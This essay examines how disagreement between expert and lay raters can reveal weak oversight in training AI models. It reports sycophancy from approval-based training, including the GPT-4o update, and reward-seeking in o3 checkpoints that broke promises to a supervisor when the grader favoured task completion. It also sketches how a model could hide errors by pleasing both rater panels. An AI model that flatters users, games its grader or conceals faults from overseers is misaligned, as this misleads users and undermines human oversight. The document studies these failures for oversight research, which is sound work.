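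Asking judges to review their own labels may not help much either. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people chose between pairs of AI responses and then explained some of their choices. In 200 cases, they were shown the response they had rejected as if it were the one they had picked. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and some defended the rejected response in detail.

### Training on users' reactions

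Meta has directly tested training on lay approval. Users of its chatbot can attach a heart emoji to a message, though only about 0.1% of messages get one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which responses would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but gave the predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

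In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate weight and by 28% with the higher one. The model's tone became more positive and bubbly. In some cases it learned to end its messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because users often leave a heart when they end a conversation warmly.

Helpfulness scores fell as the weight on hearts increased, and safety scores fell by a similar amount in both versions. The scores came from reward models trained on the judgments of annotators whom Meta calls experts, though their expertise may lie in following the company's guidelines. The fall in helpfulness could have happened because, as Han and colleagues point out, the more training effort goes into hearts, the less is left for the other two goals. This explanation is simpler than the breakdown at high scores that El-Mhamdi and Hoang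 describe, which the fall might resemble because hearts and helpfulness were positively correlated overall. The comparison was with a version trained only for helpfulness and safety, so a lower score may mean that the model improved less, and doesn't show that pursuing hearts made it worse than it was before training.

The conflict with safety is clearer, because hearts and safety were negatively correlated. Users rarely give hearts to refusals, even when refusing is right, and filtering the training data barely reduced this bias. The researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract it.

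Users of Anthropic's Claude also seem to approve of some conversations that could harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations with "disempowerment potential", roughly those that could distort a user's beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than Claude's conversations in general. The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less risky reply, so the comparison can't show that users approved because of the risky parts.

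### Learning what the grader rewards

So far, training has rewarded particular traits, such as warmth or confidence. A model might also learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run without safety training.

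The researchers first gave two copies of each version false beliefs by training them on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then took a test in which the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but can complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. If the model cared only about the task, or only about honesty, the two copies should behave alike.

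An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the difference due to the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's supposed preferences influenced later versions more than earlier ones. When the invented documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, with no mention of the grader, the results changed comparatively little. The trend was strong on two of the four main tests but mixed on the other two. The researchers examined several other explanations, including that later versions had absorbed the documents better, and thought none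 of them sufficient.

The grader in these documents was an automated program that scores code, so the study doesn't show that lay approval has the same effect. But if a model did learn to seek lay approval in this general way, removing one bias, such as a preference for confident wording, would not solve the problem, because the model would still benefit from any other fault its judges couldn't see.

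### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of a company overriding its experts in favour of user approval. OpenAI gives its own account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined the new reward from users' thumbs ratings with better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs ratings probably increased sycophancy further because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and because several changes were made at once, it is unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

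Shapira and colleagues suggest one reason such ratings might favour agreement. People who rate answers to their own prompts are likely to share any false belief in the prompt, so a correction contradicts them directly. The researchers expect more sycophancy in this case than when someone else rates the answers, but they have not tested this.

Before OpenAI launched the update, the automated evaluations generally looked good. So did an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users trying the new version with those of people using the old one. But some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether a few subjective impressions were enough reason to hold back an update that users liked, and it chose to launch.

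The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company described the responses as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

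OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call" and changed its rules. Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a launch even if they are hard to measure and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy to its pre-launch evaluations, and let volunteers try some models before launch.

This looks like an expert-lay gap that gave a correct but vague warning. The testers did not name sycophancy, and "slightly off" gave the company little to investigate. They were judging as experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's written standards for how its models should behave, not as specialists in medicine, law or mental health. They seem to have recognised a departure from the intended behaviour, which is a different skill from spotting a wrong diagnosis.

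The two groups also didn't rate the same answers, so nobody measured how much they disagreed. OpenAI's account leaves out how often expert testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If they objected to most updates, their unease about this one was weak evidence of a problem. The case shows that experts can notice problems that user ratings miss, but a single failure can't establish how reliable such warnings are.

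### Lay raters who preferred substance

The largest body of evidence in favour of lay raters comes from Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, a 2026 report on an ongoing study of how the public judges AI models. The study recruited 23,707 people in the UK and the US. Each talked to two unnamed models about whatever they liked, then said which was better. By June 2026, they had picked a winner in 50,769 comparisons of 51 models.

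Prolific counted a "taste win" when the more effective answer won without being longer or more flattering, and a "cheap win" when a less effective answer won and was longer or more flattering. Taste wins outnumbered cheap wins by 2.49 to 1. Longer answers had no advantage and, if anything, lost slightly more often.

Prolific sells access to raters like these, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they judge well. It also used LLM judges, not an expert panel, to score how effective and how flattering the answers were. If such judges share the crowd's tastes, as Jha found for three of them, the crowd will look more discerning than it is. The ratio also describes only some of the votes. According to Prolific, surface qualities decided between 6.6% and about 9% of contests, so most votes evidently fit neither category.

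In the same data, however, raters tended to prefer the more flattering answer, with an odds ratio of 1.33 for each standard deviation of difference in flattery. Allowing for each model's overall strength reduced the ratio to 1.12, so more than half of the effect came from differences between models rather than between individual answers. Raters also slightly favoured unjustified confidence over well-judged caution, which is consistent with what Hosking and colleagues found in much older models.

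These ratios roughly indicate what training on the votes would do. In Bradley-Terry terms, an extra standard deviation of flattery adds ln 1.12, or 0.11 points of reward, while an extra standard deviation of substance, with an odds ratio of 1.28, adds 0.25. Because the two traits are almost uncorrelated, training would raise flattery a little under half as fast as substance under the bell-curve assumptions. If the developer pooled all the votes without allowing for the models' strength, the values would be 0.29 and 0.40, and flattery would rise about 70% as fast as substance.

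Lay raters can therefore reward substance more than flattery and still train a model to flatter. Prolific points out that a ranking of models might not show this change, because their positions stay the same if every model becomes more agreeable at once.

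## Using the gap to find weak oversight

OpenAI's testers sensed that something was wrong with the GPT-4o update, but they had no number to weigh against the favourable user data. A developer could get one by having experts and lay judges rate the same outputs throughout training, and could then investigate the reward signal when their ratings diverge. Researchers have tested several parts of this proposal, but nobody seems to have run the whole procedure.

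### Sandwiching

The closest precursor is an experimental design called sandwiching, which Cotra (2021) proposed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Researchers choose a task at which a language model could outperform one group of people but not a group of experts. The less able group tries to get good work from the model with any help except the experts', and the experts mark the results at the end. In one of Cotra's examples, people who can't code try to train a model to write short programs as well as it would if software engineers had trained it.

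The design is practice for a time when models know more than any expert, so Cotra agreed with a commenter that the experts and their data should stay out of training completely.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a simplified version. Some participants answered exam questions on specialist subjects. Others answered questions about a 5,000-word story under a five-minute limit, which was too short to read it all. Each participant answered 100 questions with help from a chatbot that often made mistakes, then 100 without it.

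| | Exam questions | Story questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The chatbot's help closed about 55% of the gap between lay people and experts on the exam questions and about 63% on the story questions. The same calculation would show how much of the gap remains after any attempt to fix weak oversight.

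The experiment was small, with results from four people on each task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each group for scoring too high without help (84% and 89%). Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which an overseer of a real model would not. No experts took part, since both sets of questions came with answer keys. Participants were also overconfident. When their combined vote on an exam question reached the highest confidence level, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

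Sandwiching tests a method of oversight in an experiment, while the proposal here is to monitor a model that a company is training for release. The company can use expert labels to repair the reward signal, which Cotra's design forbids, but it then needs other experts to measure whether the repair worked.

### Measuring the gap during training

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot partly on lay ratings and wants to know how much to rely on those ratings for tax questions from self-employed people. (The figures in this example are invented.) Tax is one of 20 task types that the developer examines separately, because an average across all 20 could hide a large gap in one.

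The developer keeps 384 tax questions out of training. At three stages (before training on ratings, halfway through, and just before release) the current model writes 16 answers to each question. Judges then compare the answer that the reward model scores highest with one picked at random from the other 15. This compares what the model usually writes with what training is pushing it towards, which is where expert and lay scores are likely to differ most.

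Five self-employed people with no tax training and three accountants judge every comparison. They all see the same question and the same facts about the person's income, and nobody tells them which answer the reward model scored higher. Each judge must choose one of the two answers, and each panel has an odd number of judges, so there is always a majority. This avoids the need for a rule on split votes, which moved Jha's reversal rate between 2.5% and 29.8%. The judges see about a tenth of the comparisons (38) again at least a week later, with the answers in the opposite order.

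For each pair, judges say which answer is more accurate, which is clearer and which they would rather receive. Judges can still answer all three questions from one overall impression, as the psychiatrists' ratings showed. If they nearly always choose the same answer for all three, the developer should give each question to a different group of people.

Some reversals will come from random error, and the votes themselves show how much. On a given pair, let a be the chance that a lay judge picks the first answer and b the chance that an expert does. Two lay judges disagree with probability 2a(1 − a), two experts with probability 2b(1 − b), and one of each with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves:

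excess disagreement = (a − b)²

If the groups have the same leanings on every pair, the excess is zero, however noisy their judgments are. The developer averages the excess over all the comparisons and estimates its margin of error by repeatedly resampling the comparisons.

| Question | Reversal rate | Two lay judges disagree | Two experts disagree | One of each disagrees | Excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
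| More accurate | 14% | 32% | 18% | 30% | 5 points |
| Clearer | 14% | 34% | 30% | 32% | 0 points |
| Would rather receive | 18% | 36% | 28% | 36% | 4 points |

The panels reverse each other equally often on accuracy and clarity, but random error explains all the reversals on clarity. On accuracy, reversals exceed the rate expected from random error by 3 to 7 points (95% interval), so the groups differ. An excess can also arise when both groups favor the same answer but experts do so more consistently. For example, if lay judges pick the better answer 80% of the time and experts 90%, the excess is 1 point.

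The direction of the reversals helps to rule this out. The panels name opposite winners for accuracy on 54 comparisons, and in 39 of them the lay panel picks the option the reward model scores higher. If the reversals were equally likely to go either way, the number would be close to 27. On repeated comparisons, lay judges agree with their own earlier choices 72% of the time, barely more than they agree with one another (68%). Most of the disagreement within the lay panel is therefore noise, and little comes from lasting differences of opinion.

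An assistant who hasn't seen the votes runs each disputed case through the tax authority's calculator and published rules to find out who was right. The accountants were right in 40 of the 54 cases and the lay judges in eight, and neither answer was better in the other six. In 31 of the 40, the lay judges preferred an answer that confidently recommended a deduction that doesn't exist. The assistant also checks 60 of the 330 comparisons on which the panels agreed, because checking only the disputes would miss any mistake that both panels made.

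### Matching the response to the cause

When the developer explains the false deductions to the lay judges who missed them, 64% change their vote. Only 12% do so when the explanation describes an invented fault, so most of them wanted a correct answer but failed to recognise one. To catch errors that lay judges miss, the developer can use expert labels, a rubric that lists what to look for, or a tool that helps judges check.

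For tax questions, the developer should replace the lay accuracy labels with accountants' labels rather than add a few accountants' votes to a large lay pool. It should keep the lay labels for clarity, where accountants have no special authority. A rubric could require judges to look up every deduction an answer names. Lay judges who have the calculator might not need accountants at all.

The two groups differ on clarity only by random error, so more judges per comparison would make that result steadier. The gap in which answer judges would rather receive partly remains when both answers are correct. On those pairs, accountants choose the shorter answer and lay judges choose the one with a worked example. Self-employed people will be reading these answers, so the developer should follow their choice or let each user set the length. Two other possible causes of disagreement, professional convention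 and differences in the question or the information, call for changes to the expert panel or to the instructions.

After the repair, the developer measures again at the next stage. A small improvement will be hard to detect. With 384 comparisons each time, two reversal rates near 12% have to differ by about 4.6 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) compares lay raters recruited online with an AI fact-checker that had a search engine. Both judged whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, the company's language model, was accurate. The AI judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those verdicts that agreed. It was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of the human raters.

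However, on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were more accurate than the AI (71.3% against 60.5%). Using the human verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When people also saw the AI's search results and the passages it had selected from them, the combined accuracy reached 91.3%.

People's accuracy depended heavily on what the tool displayed. Search results and quotations helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the verdict was right, but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, warns that people who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer may always defer to it. For the tax questions, this favours showing lay judges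 the relevant rule and the calculator's figure without an AI's opinion of the answer.

The benefit may not last. In a later round, practised raters working alone were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%. Search results and quotations no longer helped them, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Combining the AI with these practised, unassisted raters gave 90.3% accuracy, so practice may also explain some of the earlier rise to 91.3%. The study's answer key came from high-quality human raters, so it is a weaker check than a tax calculator.

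### What it would cost

The figure of 384 comparisons comes from the usual formula for estimating a proportion. For a reversal rate of about 10% and a margin of 3 points either way at 95% confidence:

n = 1.96² × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.03² ≈ 384

Twenty task types therefore need about 7,700 comparisons from each panel. Halving the margin to 1.5 points would take four times as many.

Each comparison also needs several votes. With three accountants, five lay judges and the repeats, one task type needs 1,266 expert votes and 2,110 lay votes. At four minutes a vote, that is 84 hours of expert time and 141 hours of lay time. If accountants cost $150 an hour and lay judges cost $20 (the minimum that Bowman and colleagues' contractor paid), a round costs about $15,500 for one task type and $310,000 for 20. If every expert cost $400 an hour, as some lawyers do, 20 types would cost about $730,000. Recruitment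 and the independent checks would add to this.

Three rounds at the higher price would cost about $2.2 million, a little over half of what Mercor alone pays its contractors in a day. A company with that kind of budget might reasonably consider using experts for everything. At $10 a vote, having one accountant label each of 160,000 comparisons would cost $1.6 million, and for a single high-stakes subject that may well be the simpler choice. Measuring the gap is more useful to a developer with many task types, because it shows where experts add nothing and where their labels would only replace the users' taste with their own.

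A developer can save money by starting with 100 comparisons per task type, which gives a margin of about 6 points, and completing the full 384 only for the types that look worst. If five of the 20 types go forward, each panel judges 3,420 comparisons instead of 7,700. This approach would miss some small gaps. With 20 types and the usual 5% threshold, the developer should expect about one false alarm per round, so it should take more measurements after a first alarm before changing the training data.

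### Sending experts where they are needed

After finding a gap, a developer still has to decide which outputs the experts should label. Miranda and colleagues (2024), who created MultiPref, studied a version of this problem called routing, which means deciding which comparisons go to people and which go to an AI rater.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used disagreement between language models to choose cases for experts. Their project classified what tutors say to students, following a codebook of definitions and rules. Six models applied an early version of the codebook to 6,595 utterances, and He and colleagues scored the disagreement on each one:

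D = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n

Here p is the share of models that chose a given label, n is the number of models, and the sum runs over all the labels chosen. D is 0 if the models all agree and 1 if each picks a different label. If three of the six choose one label and three choose another, D is 0.39.

Experts labelled some of the most disputed utterances and explained their reasons, and a language model used the explanations to rewrite the codebook. With the new version, the models matched the experts' agreed labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for a codebook that the experts had refined over six months. The new method took only a few additional hours of expert work. Two automatic methods that revised the instructions without expert labels did worse than the unrevised early codebook.

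In the tax example, accountants could explain their verdicts on the answers that several LLM judges disagree about, and the developer could turn the explanations into a rubric. But if every LLM judge accepts the same false deduction, D is 0 and no accountant sees the answer. This is a real risk because some LLM judges lean towards the crowd's view. Disputed cases alone would also give a misleading estimate of the overall gap, so the developer should measure the gap on a random sample and use routing only to decide where extra labels go.

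### When both groups are fooled

Experts and lay judges may miss the same faults, so a small gap between them does not prove safety. In the tax example, the assistant checked 60 of the 330 comparisons where the panels agreed and found that both had chosen the worse answer in three. That suggests about 17 shared mistakes among all 330, though the true number could plausibly be from three to 46. There may be as many mistakes where the panels agree as where they disagree.

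Checking agreed cases is therefore essential, but it takes a lot of work when mistakes are rare. If the assistant had found no mistakes in 60 cases, the true rate could still have been as high as 5%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 checks with no mistakes.

Where no calculator exists, a developer can estimate the number of missed faults from the overlap between the faults each group finds. Suppose accountants mark 40 faults in a set of answers, lay judges mark 20, and 10 appear on both lists. The lay judges found a quarter of the accountants' faults. If they also found a quarter of all the faults, there are 80 in total, and both groups missed 30 of them. The true number is probably higher, since each group is more likely to miss a fault that the other missed. Planting known faults in correct answers gives a more direct measure, but only for the kinds of fault that somebody thought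 to plant.

### Recognising an expert

The procedure also depends on the developer's ability to find real experts. Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, argues that it takes some expertise to tell an expert from a confident impostor. A client who knows nothing about a subject is at least as likely to hire someone equally ignorant, or someone happy to hide the problems, as to hire an expert. The client also won't notice the mistake, so trial and error can't correct it. Wentworth applies the argument to people who hope to outsource alignment research to AI, but a developer choosing accountants is in a similar position.

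A reviewer of the essay replies that checking an idea is easier than coming up with it, so a non-expert can get some value from an expert. This holds for many mathematical proofs and computer programs. It is less reassuring for medical explanations, where lay people went along with wrong reasoning even though they could read all of it.

For tax questions, the developer can test candidate judges on 50 pairs of AI-written answers for which the calculator has already determined the better one, so marking the test requires no tax expertise. Anyone who scores well is an expert in the relevant sense, whatever their qualifications, so a lay judge who scores well should also get more weight. The independent checks continue to test the accountants after they are selected. In the example, the accountants were wrong in eight disputes.

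No such test is possible where nobody can establish the right answers, as with many replies to people in distress. In those cases a gap shows only that two groups disagree, and Wentworth's objection still applies. He proposes that clients learn more about the subject, and expects even partial knowledge to help. A developer's staff who understood some tax law would at least know which accountants to question.

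### Outputs that no expert can judge

Expert panels become less useful as the work gets harder to judge. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured this in *TASTE*, using AI safety research proposals written by a language model. Experienced researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and scored again. Before discussion, their preferences agreed only about 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% among judgments made after discussion and with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues compared researchers from different pairs, so the rise doesn't just come from partners persuading each other.

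The final benchmark keeps 92 comparisons in which the scores differed by at least two points, and estimated agreement on these is 77%. A developer could use the same steps to get more consistent expert labels, but those steps remove the cases that experts find hardest, where oversight may be weakest. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, too little to form a considered opinion. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the benchmark can't show whether the researchers preferred the better ones.

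AI judges can't yet replace these experts. In August 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs. Guessing would give 50%, with a standard error of about 5 points, so this result is only narrowly better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

Models can nevertheless outdo experts at tasks where the results don't depend on opinion. Cotra gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human and probably makes moves that top players couldn't reliably recognise as good. If experts had rejected one of those moves and lay judges had liked it, their disagreement would have been a false alarm, and only the outcome of the game could have shown this. As models overtake experts in a subject, the developer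 has to rely more on measured results and less on the panel.

That point hasn't arrived for much ordinary professional work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its own employees. Its staff could still recognise work that fell short.

When no better-qualified judges exist, a developer could compare the same people under different conditions. A commenter on Cotra's post suggests creating the less able group by giving capable people too little time or hiding relevant facts from them. Experts could judge an output in five minutes, then again after a day with search tools and colleagues. If the slower verdicts often reverse the quick ones, the quick ones are weak oversight. Cotra expects methods that work for people at several levels of ability to keep working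 when a model becomes slightly better than the best of them. This is plausible for a small improvement, but a model that improves quickly may surpass them by a wide margin.

### Training against the warning

Penalising the gap directly can hide a model's errors without fixing them. If a developer lowers the reward for any answer on which experts and lay judges disagree, the model can increase its reward by writing answers that both groups accept, whether or not they are correct. Suppose the accountants had been spotting false deductions because the model never cited a rule for them. If the model learns to cite a rule that sounds right, the reversal rate could fall from 14% to 6% while the number of false deductions stays the same.

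Correcting the lay labels is safer than rewarding agreement between the panels, because the model is then rewarded for accuracy. It still carries some of the same risk, since a model trained on accountants' votes may learn what those accountants overlook. The accountants who measure the gap should therefore not also supply training labels, and the two groups should preferably come from different firms. The verdicts and test questions used to measure the gap should never enter the training data.

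Even a separate panel loses some of its value with use. If the developer trains 20 versions of the model and releases the one with the smallest gap, that choice favours versions whose errors both groups miss, though far more weakly than training on the gap would. The independent checks can show when this has happened. When the gap shrinks, the repair has worked if the calculator also finds fewer errors. If the errors remain, the developer should stop relying on the gap for that task type until new judges, or a new kind of check, can detect the fault again.
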